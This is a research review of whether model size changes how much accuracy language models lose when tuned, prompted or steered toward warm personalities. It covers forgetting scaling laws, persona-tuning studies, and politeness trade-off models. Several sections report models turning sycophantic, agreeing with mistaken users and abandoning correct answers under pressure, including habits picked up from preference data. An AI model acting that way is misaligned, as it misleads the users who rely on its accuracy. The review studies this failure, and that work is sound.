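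Ramasesh and colleagues tried several learning rates at each model size and compared the best trade-offs between old and new tasks, whereas Luo and colleagues used one rate for all four BLOOMZ models. Warmth training is much gentler than training on either the house numbers or the five writing tasks. The Oxford researchers used 3,667 replies, compared with 100,000 examples for BLOOMZ, and most of their models kept their MMLU scores. This evidence suggests that the image result is the better guide to how forgetting should vary with model size in warmth training.

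### Scaling laws for forgetting

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that relates a model's performance to quantities such as its size. Performance here means log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token, or word fragment, averaged over a text. A higher loss means the model predicted the text less well.

Kalajdzievski (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, tuned Llama 2 7B with LoRA and measured forgetting F as the tuned model's loss on the original model's own predictions for Wikipedia text. Forgetting turned out to depend mainly on how well the model had learned the new data:

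F = s − c·L

L is the loss on the fine-tuning data, and c and s are fitted constants, about 1.73 and 2.05 for a set of instruction-following examples. Each fall of 0.1 in L therefore came with a rise of about 0.17 in F. A second formula relates forgetting to the amount of training:

F = K − k·[(a/P)^α + (b/T)^β]^ρ

P is the number of parameters trained, T is the number of training steps, and the other letters are fitted constants. Forgetting (F) rises with both P and T. With the published constants for the same data, raising P from 20 million to 640 million at 200 steps increases F from about 0.86 to 0.91.

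P counts the parameters that LoRA trains inside one 7B model, whose total size never changed, so that result doesn't show that larger models forget more. Kalajdzievski does suggest that larger models forget more because they learn the new data better, which would be another explanation for the BLOOMZ result. If so, comparing personality-tuned models at equal warmth would remove much of the difference in forgetting between larger and smaller models.

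Bethune and colleagues varied the size itself. They pretrained five models of one design, from 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, and fine-tuned all the parameters on 12 kinds of text, for 1,500 runs in total. Their formula for the loss on pretraining text after fine-tuning is

L_after = L_before + A·D^β / ((1 + B·p)·N)^α + E

L_before is the same loss before fine-tuning, N is the model's size in parameters, D is the number of distinct tokens in the fine-tuning data, and p is the fraction of pretraining text mixed into the training. A, B, E, α and β are positive constants fitted separately for each kind of text. Because N is in the denominator, forgetting shrinks as model size grows. The exponent α ranges from 0.32 to 0.81, so a tenfold increase in model size divides the middle term by about 2 to 6.5.

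This worked example uses Bethune and colleagues' constants for the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange (A = 47, α = 0.56, β = 0.28, E = 0.05), with 3 million tokens of fine-tuning data and no pretraining text mixed in. Only N changes from row to row. The last two rows extend the formula far beyond the sizes they tested.

| Model size | Middle term | Total rise in loss | Fall in typical probability of the correct token |
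|---|---|---|---|
| 41M | 0.167 | 0.217 | 20% |
| 1.27B | 0.024 | 0.074 | 7% |
| 8B | 0.009 | 0.059 | 6% |
| 70B | 0.003 | 0.053 | 5% |

Between 41 million and 1.27 billion parameters, size makes a large difference. Between 8 and 70 billion, the middle term still falls by a factor of more than three, but it is already so small that the total barely changes. The remaining term, E, doesn't depend on size. Bethune and colleagues attribute it to restarting training at a higher learning rate than pretraining ended with, which undoes some of the benefit of lowering the rate. Taken at face value, their law implies that small models forget more, but that the difference has mostly gone by the sizes in the Oxford experiment.

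The extrapolation is shaky. When the researchers fitted the law to models of up to 334 million parameters and used it to predict the loss of the two larger ones, the average error was 0.83%. On a loss of 3, that is 0.025, as large as the whole middle term at 1.27 billion parameters. The larger models were also pretrained on more text, which could account for some of the apparent benefit of size. Size is also not the only factor in the formula. With B = 892 for Stack Exchange, mixing in 1% of pretraining text reduces the middle term as much as making the model ten times larger.

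### Instruction tuning in released models

Developers often release both a raw and an instruction-tuned version of the same model, so researchers can compare the two at sizes that few academic groups could train. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, found that instruction tuning raised log loss on human-written Wikipedia articles, stories and programming solutions. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, which they tested from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, log loss rose more in the larger models, the reverse of what Bethune and colleagues found. The pattern did not hold consistently in the Llama families.

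This result is limited evidence about forgetting, for two reasons. The developers chose the instruction tuning and may not have given every model size the same amount. Log loss on human writing can also rise without any loss of knowledge. Cao and colleagues treat the rise as a loss of diversity, since an instruction-tuned model concentrates its probability on fewer ways of continuing a text, and human authors often choose others. Even so, the result counts against any general rule that further training disturbs larger models less.

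### High exam scores and wrong answers

The largest gap in the forgetting view is that it doesn't explain why some models, such as Mistral-Small in the Oxford experiment, give more wrong answers in conversation even though they keep their benchmark scores.

Part of the explanation could be that a model's score can stay about the same while many of its answers change. Kalajdzievski's model scored 54.1% on a set of difficult science questions before tuning on the instruction-following examples and 52.0% afterwards, yet only 67.2% of its answers matched the original model's. As many as 17% of the questions could have gone from right to wrong, with 15% going from wrong to right. Average loss on Wikipedia text also doesn't show which abilities will suffer. Instruction-following tuning halved the number of harmful requests that the model refused, from 32 out of 50 to 16, while tuning on news articles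 lowered the science score much more and refusals less.

Tuning can also affect how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (Moore, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) compared raw and instruction-tuned versions of 15 models with 1 to 13 billion parameters and found that instruction tuning made this match significantly worse. A model could still rank the right answer first on an exam but with less confidence, and then abandon it when a user disagrees. Nobody has shown this in warm models, but a multiple-choice score would not reveal it.

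Forgetting also cannot explain the errors that a warm system prompt caused in Qwen-32B without any fine-tuning. A learned habit of agreeing with mistaken users would not show up in the scaling laws, because they describe average loss over ordinary text, and very little of that text consists of someone stating a false belief and waiting for a reply.

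## Whether larger models separate tone from content better

Apart from any difference in forgetting, larger models might lose less accuracy because they are better at changing their tone without changing their answers. If so, the advantage should also appear when a prompt or steering changes the tone, since neither can make a model forget anything.

If larger models separate tone from content better, they should lose less accuracy on factual and reasoning questions than smaller models tuned to an equally strong personality. Fewer of their individual answers should also change, even where average accuracy stays the same.

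Researchers usually measure the strength of a model's personality by having it fill in a questionnaire, which shows how the model describes itself but not necessarily how it talks to users.

### Llama 3 at 8 and 70 billion parameters

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BIG5-CHAT*, gave Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters high or low levels of the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits in psychology: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Both models have long been surpassed by newer ones, but like the two Llamas in the Oxford experiment, they belong to one family and differ almost ninefold in size.

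The researchers began with 846,304 Facebook posts paired with their authors' trait scores, and fine-tuned copies of the 8B model to write like people with a high or low level of each trait. They then had the 70B model write replies in 10,000 invented social situations. At each word, they added half of the small model's score for every possible next word to the large model's own score:

z = z_70B + 0.5 · z_trait

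This produced 100,000 short exchanges for supervised fine-tuning and preference training, both with LoRA. In preference training, the rejected answer was the reply showing the opposite level of the trait.

For the 70B model, the average over five kinds of test rose from 54.5 to about 60 after supervised fine-tuning and fell to about 51 after preference training. Li and colleagues conclude that training on their data does not impair question answering. Their published average for the 8B model covers a different set of tests, so a comparison by size has to use the tests that both models took. Averaging over the ten trait settings (a high and a low level of each trait) gives these scores, in per cent:

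| Test | 8B original | 8B supervised | 8B preference | 70B original | 70B supervised | 70B preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 53.5 | 48.1 | 48.5 | 58.6 | 54.1 | 54.2 |
| GSM8K | 64.7 | 13.3 | 54.7 | 80.6 | 82.7 | 81.0 |
| MMLU | 51.2 | 40.8 | 28.7 | 74.5 | 72.2 | 52.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 51.8 | 50.3 | 32.9 | 27.0 | 76.3 | 39.2 |
| Average of all seven other shared tests | 43.6 | 33.1 | 36.1 | 52.8 | 52.6 | 47.3 |

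The average in the last row includes TruthfulQA, GSM8K and MMLU but leaves out CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. Supervised fine-tuning lowered this average by more than 10 points for the 8B model and by almost nothing for the 70B model. Preference training lowered it by 7.4 points for the 8B model and 5.5 for the 70B model. Taken at face value, the supervised result strongly supports the claim.

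### How much of this is answer format

Most of the 8B model's loss after supervised fine-tuning comes from GSM8K, a school mathematics test. Without it, the average loss is 3.7 points for the 8B model and 0.5 for the 70B model. The 8B model probably kept its mathematical ability, because its score on MathQA, a multiple-choice mathematics test, rose slightly after the same training. The GSM8K loss more likely comes from the style of the training replies, which are single turns of small talk. A model that imitates them too broadly will give a number without working through the steps, and GSM8K problems are hard to solve that way.

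If that explanation is right, the 70B model did what the claim predicts. It learned a tone from the same conversations but apparently still wrote out its working on mathematics problems.

Answer format also explains most of the 70B model's apparent improvement. CommonsenseQA has five options, so guessing scores 20%, and the original 70B model scored only 27.0% while the 8B model scored 51.8%. The 70B model was probably giving its answers in a form that the scoring software handled badly, and supervised fine-tuning probably happened to fix this, since the larger model is very unlikely to know less about everyday life. Without CommonsenseQA, the 70B model averages 56.2% on the remaining eight tests both before and after supervised fine-tuning.

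Preference training distorted the scores in the other direction. After training for high agreeableness, the 70B model's MMLU score fell from 74.5% to 34.3%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, while its GSM8K score rose from 80.6% to 87.3%. Training that destroyed most of the model's knowledge would be unlikely to improve its mathematics, so the model probably retained much of that knowledge but no longer picked answers in the way the test required. Averaged over all ten settings, preference training lowered each model's MMLU score by about 22.5 points, so the larger size did not reduce the loss.

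Of these tests, TruthfulQA, which tests popular misconceptions, comes closest to measuring the kind of accuracy that the Oxford researchers measured. After supervised fine-tuning, the 8B model lost 5.4 points on it and the 70B model lost 4.5, with odds ratios of 1.24 and 1.20. After preference training, the losses were 5.0 and 4.4 points. Each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the gaps between the two sizes are too small to mean much.

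Agreeableness is the trait closest to warmth. Both models scored higher on TruthfulQA when trained for high agreeableness than for low, with both kinds of training. After supervised fine-tuning, for example, the 70B model scored 54.4% with high agreeableness and 51.6% with low. The general loss on TruthfulQA therefore does not seem to come from making the models kinder.

The drop in TruthfulQA scores may not even result from training. Li and colleagues named the trait and its level in the prompt when they tested the trained models, so every score reflects both training and prompting. Models without this training also scored lower on TruthfulQA when a one-sentence prompt told them to be a person with the trait, by 4.3 points at 8B and 6.3 at 70B. At 70B, this prompt alone lowered the score more than training and prompting combined.

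### The larger model took on the traits more fully

The 70B Llama 3 model ended up with stronger personalities than the 8B model. On a 44-item questionnaire scored from 1 to 5, the average gap between high and low levels of a trait after supervised fine-tuning was 2.8 points for the 8B model and 3.7 for the 70B model, close to the maximum of 4. On a 120-item questionnaire, the gaps were 2.4 for the 8B model and 3.7 for the 70B model. After preference training, the 8B model scored 3.8 for neuroticism on the longer questionnaire when it was supposed to be high and 3.7 when it was supposed to be low. The 70B model scored 5.0 and 1.1.

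This makes the larger model's results somewhat more impressive, since its personality changed more and it lost no more accuracy. But part of the difference in personality existed before any training. With only the one-sentence instruction, the gap on the longer questionnaire was 3.5 points for the 70B model and 2.4 for the 8B model. Larger models are generally better at following instructions, including instructions to fill in a questionnaire in character.

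The larger model also had an advantage in training because it had written most of the replies that both models were trained on. Those replies were closer to its usual writing than to the 8B model's. Similarly, GPT-4o was trained on its own warm rewrites in the Oxford experiment. Some of the 8B model's extra damage may come from imitating a different model's writing.

### Steering Qwen models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters

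Comparing two model sizes cannot show whether a trend is steady. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities*, compared five Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. They changed the models' traits by steering individual neurons, the units in a network whose activity varies with the text.

The researchers run a model on examples of a high and a low level of a trait and record how often each neuron is active. If a neuron's rate differs between the two sets by more than a threshold, they treat it as specific to the trait. While the model answers test questions, they raise the activity of the neurons associated with the desired level and suppress those associated with the opposite level. The model answers every question with and without this steering, under otherwise identical settings.

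Chen and colleagues measure the effect at each model size as the median size of the change in accuracy, whether a gain or a loss, over the ten trait settings. On GSM8K and on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, the effect was largest at 7B and dropped almost to the level of noise at 14B. On IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys verifiable instructions such as a word limit, it stayed large at every size. The researchers infer that larger models develop ways of reasoning that a persona disturbs less and less, while their style remains flexible, which is very close to the claim that they separate tone from content.

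Higher starting accuracy could explain why the loss grows with model size up to 7B, without any change in how models handle personality. Without steering, the 0.5B model solves only 14.1% of GSM8K problems, so it cannot lose more than 14.1 points, whereas the 7B model solves 81.6%. Starting accuracy does not explain why the loss shrinks at 14B, because that model starts highest, at 89.6%.

One objection is that the same procedure may have steered the 14B model more weakly. Chen and colleagues rely on earlier validation of the method and do not match trait strength across sizes. The IFEval results are partial evidence against this objection, since steering that hardly affected the 14B model should not have changed its instruction-following so much. Still, the whole case for a protective effect of size depends on one model at the top of the range.

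Personality is also a doubtful explanation for the effects. In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, all ten settings raised the average IFEval score, by 10.9 to 15.1 points, and lowered the average on BIG-Bench Hard. A sociable and a withdrawn personality should not both make a model better at counting words and worse at logic. Altering that many neurons may have similar effects whichever trait they represent. A useful control would alter the same number of randomly chosen neurons. If the effects on reasoning still vanished at 14 billion parameters, the finding would be about robustness to interference in general.

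Even a flawless steering experiment would be only indirect evidence about personality tuning. Steering pushes the model toward a trait at every word, even in the middle of a calculation, and the model can't learn where the trait belongs. Tuning on warm replies can teach it to greet a user warmly and then do the arithmetic as before. But those replies can also teach it bad habits, however well it withstands steering.

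### Thinking and Feeling in models of 3 to 8 billion parameters

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *More Than Just Style*, trained two pairs of models, Llama 3.2 3B with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B with Qwen2.5 7B. They used the Thinking/Feeling dimension of the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, a popular personality test. "Thinking" means a preference for logic and consistency, and "Feeling" means a preference for personal values and consideration for others. Feeling is plausibly related to warmth, though not the same.

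Each model was trained with LoRA on 12,159 preference pairs, each containing two answers to the same prompt, one in each style. Scores changed by less than 1.2 points from the original models in 22 of 24 comparisons on three tests of basic capability: ARC-Easy (school science questions), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and GSM8K. The other two changes were both on BoolQ with the smallest Llama, whose Thinking version lost 2.25 points and whose Feeling version gained 1.65.

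All the changes are too small to show whether the larger models changed less than the smaller ones at equal strength, which would fit the claim. With 2,000 questions and an accuracy near 85%, each score has a standard error of about 0.8 points. The GSM8K results for Qwen are nearly useless as well. Liu and colleagues report 11.5% and 15.5% for the original Qwen models, while Chen and colleagues measured 66.2% and 81.6% for the same two. Scoring rules can cause a gap that large. The Feeling version of the 3B Llama scored 78.4% when any number in its reply could count as the answer, and 13.1% in another run that counted only the last number.

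The method itself may explain why so little changed. For each pair of answers, preference training of this kind minimises

−log σ(β · m)

where m is the amount by which training has widened the gap in log-probability between the preferred and the rejected answer, σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant that the researchers choose. Liu and colleagues set β to 1, so a widening of 3 already brings σ to 0.95 and leaves little to gain. Li and colleagues set it to 0.1, which requires a widening of 30 for the same result. A model trained with the lower value has a reason to move much further from its starting point, and this could be why preference training disrupted MMLU so badly in the earlier experiment.

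Scores on tests of how the models interpret what people say changed far more than scores on the capability tests. In Circa, the model labels indirect replies, such as "I'd rather just go to bed" in answer to an invitation, as yes, no, conditional or unclear. In CommitmentBank, it judges whether a speaker is committed to the truth of a statement. The table gives changes in percentage points from the original model to its Feeling version. The first column of results shows the change in the share of Feeling answers on a 46-item questionnaire, and the others show changes in accuracy.

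| Model | Feeling answers | ARC-Easy | BoolQ | Circa | CommitmentBank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | +19.6 | −0.2 | +1.7 | −34.9 | +7.0 |
| Llama 8B | +15.2 | −0.9 | −0.4 | −14.4 | −16.4 |
| Qwen 3B | +15.2 | −0.1 | −0.9 | −3.5 | −10.0 |
| Qwen 7B | +8.7 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −3.3 | −5.6 |

On Circa, the larger Llama lost much less accuracy than the smaller one, and the two Qwen models lost about the same. On CommitmentBank, the larger Qwen lost less than the smaller one, but the larger Llama lost 16.4 points while the smaller one improved. Larger size gave no consistent advantage across these four models.

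The Feeling versions lost accuracy on Circa because they chose a definite interpretation less often. The 3B Llama's share of "unclear" labels rose from 24% to 72%. The science and reading tests did not detect this change in judgement. Format might explain some of the CommitmentBank result. Only 77 of the 1,009 replies from the 8B Llama's Feeling version gave just the single label required, compared with 580 from the original, although nearly all of the replies still began with a clear label.

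In the first column, the larger model in each family moved less towards Feeling, which also complicates the idea that larger models take on traits more fully. The Qwen 7B model's shift of 8.7 points amounts to four questions out of 46. The order reversed when the models were prompted. The share of Feeling answers differed between a Feeling prompt and a Thinking prompt by 93 points in Qwen 7B and by 80 in Qwen 3B. The questionnaire results from the two training studies are consistent with each other if larger models are better at playing a personality on request but do not necessarily take on more of it from a given amount of training. Li and colleagues always prompted for the personality, even with their trained models.

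The larger models lost less accuracy, but their personality also shifted less, so the smaller losses are not evidence that they separate tone from content better. Dividing the Circa loss by the shift in Feeling answers gives 1.8 points of accuracy lost per point of personality shift for Llama 3B and 0.9 for Llama 8B, so the larger Llama did better on this measure. The smaller Qwen did better, with 0.2 at 3B and 0.4 at 7B. A few different answers on the questionnaire would change either pair of ratios considerably.

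### Persona prompts and stability

In *Persona Non Grata*, Guerra-Solano and Li (2026) gave five Llama and Qwen models 41 personas, such as a lawyer, an old person or a religious person, and had them answer about 5,000 multiple-choice questions. They repeated this in 48 settings, combining four ways of wording the persona, four ways of wording the question and three levels of randomness in the output.

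They measured stability in several ways. One is the average difference in accuracy between two settings with the same persona. Another looks at individual questions and is defined as

1 − (questions answered correctly in every setting) / (questions answered correctly in at least one)

averaged over personas. Lower values mean greater stability on both measures.

| Model | Mean accuracy | Average difference between settings (points) | Correct answers not shared by all settings |
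|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 35.1% | 3.7 | 99.96% |
| Llama 8B | 63.3% | 3.0 | 78.3% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 43.7% | 6.6 | 98.6% |
| Qwen 7B | 67.8% | 1.0 | 57.7% |
| Qwen 14B | 73.7% | 1.6 | 52.8% |

Accuracy mostly varied less between settings in larger models, but it varied more in Qwen 14B than in Qwen 7B. Guerra-Solano and Li attribute this exception to the half of the question wordings that ask the model to explain its reasoning. They argue that writing out reasoning helps large models but mostly does not help small ones, so these wordings create a gap in accuracy unrelated to personas.

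The two Qwen models' error rates support this. Asking for an explanation reduced the 14B model's errors by about 2.5 points and hardly changed the 7B model's. But the same request reduced Llama 8B's errors by about 3 points, so the benefit does not depend on size alone.

The measure based on individual questions is the stricter of the two, and it depends heavily on the model's baseline accuracy. A model with an independent 95% chance of answering a question correctly in each of the 48 settings would get it right in all of them only about 9% of the time. Weak models, which often guess, will look extremely unstable with or without a persona. They also make more formatting mistakes. The scoring program could not read 19% of Qwen 1.5B's replies, compared with 0.1% of Qwen 14B's.

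More importantly, these figures measure how much wording and randomness affect a model with a given persona, not how much accuracy it loses by having the persona. An additional analysis comes closer to measuring that loss by varying the persona while holding the other settings fixed. Accuracy differed more between personas in Llama 1B than in Llama 8B, as the claim predicts. Yet even in the larger models, changing the persona considerably affected which questions they got right. Under the stricter version of the claim, those changed answers count against the larger models.

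In other prompting results, which model size loses more accuracy depends on the test. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, Thinking and Feeling prompts lowered Qwen 3B's score on ARC-Easy by about 2 points and Qwen 7B's by about 1. On BoolQ, the same prompts lowered the 7B model's score by about 4 points and barely affected the 3B model's.

### Which experiments test the claim directly

The two training studies come closest to testing directly whether larger models separate tone from content better, because they tune models of different sizes from the same family and score their answers before and after. However, neither study compares the sizes at equal strength of personality. This difference puts the larger model at a disadvantage in *BIG5-CHAT*, so its steady scores after supervised fine-tuning are the best evidence that larger models do separate the two better. In *More Than Just Style*,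 the larger models show no clear advantage even though the difference favours them. The steering and prompting studies are only suggestive, because they measure how well a model tolerates a disturbance, not what it learns from examples.

The direct evidence supports a narrower claim. After supervised fine-tuning on small talk, a 70B model kept to the form that a mathematics problem requires much better than an 8B model did. It was not clearly better at staying truthful, since both lost about 5 points on TruthfulQA. Nearly all of these tests also used bare questions, with no upset or mistaken user. In the Oxford experiment, warm models lost the most accuracy when the user was sad and held a false belief, and that situation requires choosing what to say to a person as well as how to say it.

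## The case that larger models learn social trade-offs more faithfully

Larger models may lose more accuracy when tuned for warmth because of what they learn from human writing. Language models learn from it how people handle questions that are partly social, such as what to tell a sad user who holds a false belief. In human writing, warm wording tends to go with softened truths and avoided disagreements. A larger model predicts text better, so it should learn that link more exactly. Training a model to use warm wording should then also make it more likely to soften truths and avoid disagreements, and this side effect should be stronger in larger models.

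Ibrahim and colleagues hypothesize that warmth and accommodation are linked. They infer this from research on human communication, which associates warmth with attending to others' feelings and sometimes with not contradicting them. They did not count how often the two occur together in training text. They suggest the link could also come from post-training, if the people who rate replies reward warmth over correctness. In that case, its strength would depend on both each developer's ratings and how well a model predicts human writing.

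*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers a mechanism by which training on warm, accurate replies could bring in a habit that those replies don't contain. In this account, a model learns during pretraining to simulate many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Each training example is evidence about what sort of character would give that reply to that message. The paper mentions models that were trained to use archaic bird names and then gave the number of US states as 38, as it was in the 19th century. A warm reply could likewise be evidence of a speaker who avoids contradicting friends.

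### An invented example

Suppose a model distinguishes three kinds of speaker: a plain expert, a candid friend who is warm and says when someone is wrong, and a soother who is warm and often lets mistakes pass. Before warmth training, it gives a 90% probability that the assistant is the expert, 4% that it is the friend, and 6% that it is the soother. These numbers are invented.

The model now trains on a warm reply to an ordinary question. A plain expert would write such a reply 1% of the time, while a candid friend and a soother would each write one 30% of the time. To update the probability of each speaker, we multiply its starting probability by its chance of writing the reply, then rescale the results to add up to 100%. After two such replies, the probabilities are about 1% for the plain expert, 40% for the candid friend and 59% for the soother. This nearly rules out the plain expert,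 but the replies don't help distinguish between the two warm speakers because neither reply involved a mistaken user.

Suppose also that soothers agree with a mistaken user half the time and the other two kinds 5% of the time. A larger model has learned these rates exactly, while a smaller one has learned them only roughly, with a rate of 20% for soothers. The table shows how often each model would agree with a mistaken user.

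| Stage | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Before warmth training | 8% | 6% |
| After two warm replies to ordinary questions | 32% | 14% |
| After five more warm replies, each correcting a user | 8% | 11% |

The larger model's rate of agreement quadruples even though no training reply contains a false statement. But the five warm corrections also help the larger model more. It predicts that a soother will correct people only half the time, so five corrections are strong evidence that the speaker is a candid friend. The smaller model predicts that soothers will correct people most of the time, so it learns less from the same replies. Better predictions about people can therefore increase or reduce the loss of accuracy, depending on what the training examples reveal about the speaker.

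Real training adjusts parameters in small steps and may not follow this arithmetic. Marks and colleagues also leave open how much their account depends on model size.

### How people weigh kindness against truth

Cognitive scientists have a mathematical model of how people trade off being informative against being kind. In *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals* (2020), Yoon, Tessler and colleagues asked 202 people what a speaker would say to someone who, for example, had recited a poem and wanted to know how good it was. The speaker's true opinion ranged from zero to three hearts. Participants could choose "terrible", "bad", "good" or "amazing", each after "It was" or "It wasn't". The instructions gave the speaker the goal of being informative, kind, or both.

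In the model, a speaker with true opinion s prefers remarks w with a high total value U:

U = ω_inf · ln P(s | w) + ω_soc · E[V | w] + ω_pres · ln P(φ | w) − C(w)

The first term is high when the listener can work out the true opinion from the remark. The second is the average number of hearts the listener will infer, so it rewards flattery regardless of the truth. The third rewards remarks that make the speaker seem to have a particular mixture of motives φ, where 1 means purely informative and 0 purely kind. C(w) is a small penalty for longer remarks. The three weights ω sum to 1. The probability of choosing a remark is proportional to exp(αU), where α sets how reliably the speaker picks the best one.

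For a terrible poem, "It was terrible" scores best on informing and "It was amazing" scores best on kindness. The third term explains why people often say neither. "It wasn't terrible" tells the listener little, but it suggests a speaker who cares about both honesty and feelings. Participants used such negated remarks most when the poem was bad and the speaker wanted to be both informative and kind. The model with all three terms explained the choices at least 50,000 times better than any version with fewer. These are the weights that fitted best:

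| Speaker's goal | Informing | Kindness | Self-presentation | Motives to project (φ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Kind | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Both | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.54 | 0.36 |

Even speakers who only wanted to be kind gave a quarter of the weight to being informative. Honesty and kindness also conflict only when the truth is unwelcome. A language model that learned this trade-off faithfully should therefore lose accuracy when a user is attached to a mistake, but lose very little when a stranger asks a trivia question.

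Real conversation offers more choices than eight fixed remarks. *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (2025) notes that models of this kind have mostly explained choices among a few set phrases, while people speaking freely have many ways to be polite. For example, someone can praise the second verse and then say that the ending doesn't work. People with more ways to phrase a reply less often have to give up truth to be kind, so the weights in the table probably exaggerate how much truth an assistant would have to sacrifice.

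### Measuring the trade-off in language models

Liu, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?*, tested seven models that are now old, including Llama 2 70B, Mixtral 8x7B and GPT-4. The model plays a guide who helps tourists pick tasty mushrooms. It can say things like "Spots are +1", which may be true or false, and may or may not lead the tourist to a better mushroom. The researchers fitted each model's choices to

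U = λ · helpfulness + (1 − λ) · honesty

so that λ runs from 0, for a speaker who cares only about truth, to 1, for one who cares only about the tourist's choice. Helpfulness here means usefulness to a decision, not kindness, so the experiment bears on personality tuning only by analogy.

Reasoning step by step before answering raised λ from 0.68 to 0.90 in the chat version of Llama 2 and from 0.50 to 0.85 in the instruction-tuned Mixtral. These models told more lies, mostly useful ones. The same reasoning barely changed λ for GPT-4 (0.35 to 0.32) or GPT-4 Turbo (0.32 to 0.35). Both were always truthful and usually helpful. When a truthful and helpful remark was available, the most capable models found it and did not have to trade one quality for the other.

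The researchers then made the model choose between making a particular remark and staying silent. When GPT-4 Turbo reasoned first and had no further instructions, it would not endorse false statements however useful they were, although people in the original mushroom experiment did endorse useful ones. When told to focus on helpfulness, GPT-4 Turbo endorsed false statements too, and did so more often when they were more useful. Weaker models responded erratically to such instructions, and the instruction-tuned Mixtral became less truthful when told to be honest. The most capable model was therefore the best at reproducing the human trade-off on request, as the argument about size predicts, but by default it was more truthful than people.

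Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, applied the polite-speech model directly. They gave language models the same stories about poems and cakes, with opinions from one to five stars, and estimated the same weights. They compared models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI by amount of reasoning, not by size. When no goal was specified, the reasoning versions projected a more informative mixture of motives, with φ about 0.2 higher than in the versions without reasoning. For OpenAI and Google, the two versions were different models (ChatGPT-4o and o4-mini, for example), so reasoning may not be the only cause.

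Prompting the models to make someone feel good, rather than give informative feedback, affected them much more than the same goal affected people. All three model families moved to a pattern that Murthy and colleagues had expected from sycophancy, with low weight on informing and on the listener's feelings and high weight on seeming kind. The change was sharpest between no reasoning and a little reasoning. More reasoning thus made the models more informative by default but more sycophantic when prompted to please. Greater capability could therefore worsen the effect of personality tuning if the tuning works like a standing instruction to please, but it should help if the tuning only changes the wording.

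In a separate experiment, Murthy and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of preference data with two training algorithms. The choice of starting model seemed to affect the final weights more than the data or the algorithm, and most of the change came in the first quarter of training. This suggests a model's balance between truth and kindness is largely in place before preference training. Both starting models had already been through their developers' instruction tuning, so the result doesn't show that the balance comes from human text.

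### Where in training the agreement arises

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, looked for the origin of sycophancy in 13 saved versions of five model lines, from raw pretrained models to released assistants. They put a claim such as "I think the answer is B" before a multiple-choice question and measured how far it moved the model's probabilities. With â as the model's own answer and x as the suggested one, the lead is

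ln P(â) − ln P(x)

and the push is the amount by which the suggestion reduces that lead. The model switches to x only if the push is at least as large as the lead, so a model can change its answer less often either because suggestions move it less or because it was surer to begin with.

Every raw model deferred to claims in the prompt and gave more weight to a professor than to someone who is usually wrong, so this deference comes from pretraining. Giving way in conversation came from post-training instead. When a user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", raw models largely kept their answers, while every post-trained version gave them up more often than the raw model it came from.

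Only part of this fits the idea that models copy a social habit from human text. Models learn to rank sources by credibility from text, but this is sensible reasoning about evidence and has little to do with sparing feelings. Giving way to an unsupported objection looks more like a social habit, and it mostly appears after pretraining. Post-training might bring out a character who dislikes conflict, which is consistent with the account by Marks and colleagues, but then the choice of post-training matters at least as much as how well the model predicts text. In the Oxford experiment, the user's false belief was included with the question, so giving way is the more relevant of the two behaviours. Yao and colleagues tested only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so their results are about the stage of training, not model size.

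A model can also learn to agree with users from training data that contains no examples of such agreement. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rate at which the open model OLMo 3 7B abandoned correct answers under pressure rose from 12% to 32% during preference training. Only 11 examples in the data set involved a user correcting a fact, and none showed the model wrongly giving in.

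The cause was the pair of models that wrote the examples. For about half of the data, Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred answers and Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected ones, and Qwen3-32B gave way to users 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. Preference training moves a model towards the writer of the preferred answers and away from the writer of the rejected ones, so the trained model picked up this difference along with the difference in quality. A model trained on that part of the data alone gave way at a rate of 35%, and swapping the preferred and rejected answers lowered the rate to 0.6%. Across 15 pairs of writers, the logarithm of the ratio between the two writers' rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate.

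This supports the claim that training can make a model more accommodating even when no single reply in the training data shows accommodation. Plain supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers produced less than half of the increase. The Oxford researchers used supervised fine-tuning, so they may have seen less of this effect than a developer who uses preference pairs would. The character training that Maiya and colleagues published does use such pairs, so if the teacher model agrees with users more readily than the model being trained, the trained model could pick up that habit along with the character.

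### Warmth and agreement inside models

If a model has learned to link warmth with accommodation, the two should also be linked in its internal activity. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) reports that steering a model away from sycophancy also made its replies much less warm. Steering towards warmth at the same time did not make up for this, even after the researchers removed the part of the warmth direction that overlapped with sycophancy. However, in their plots, internal activity for sycophantic answers lay close to activity for cold answers, whereas a simple link would put it near activity for warm ones.

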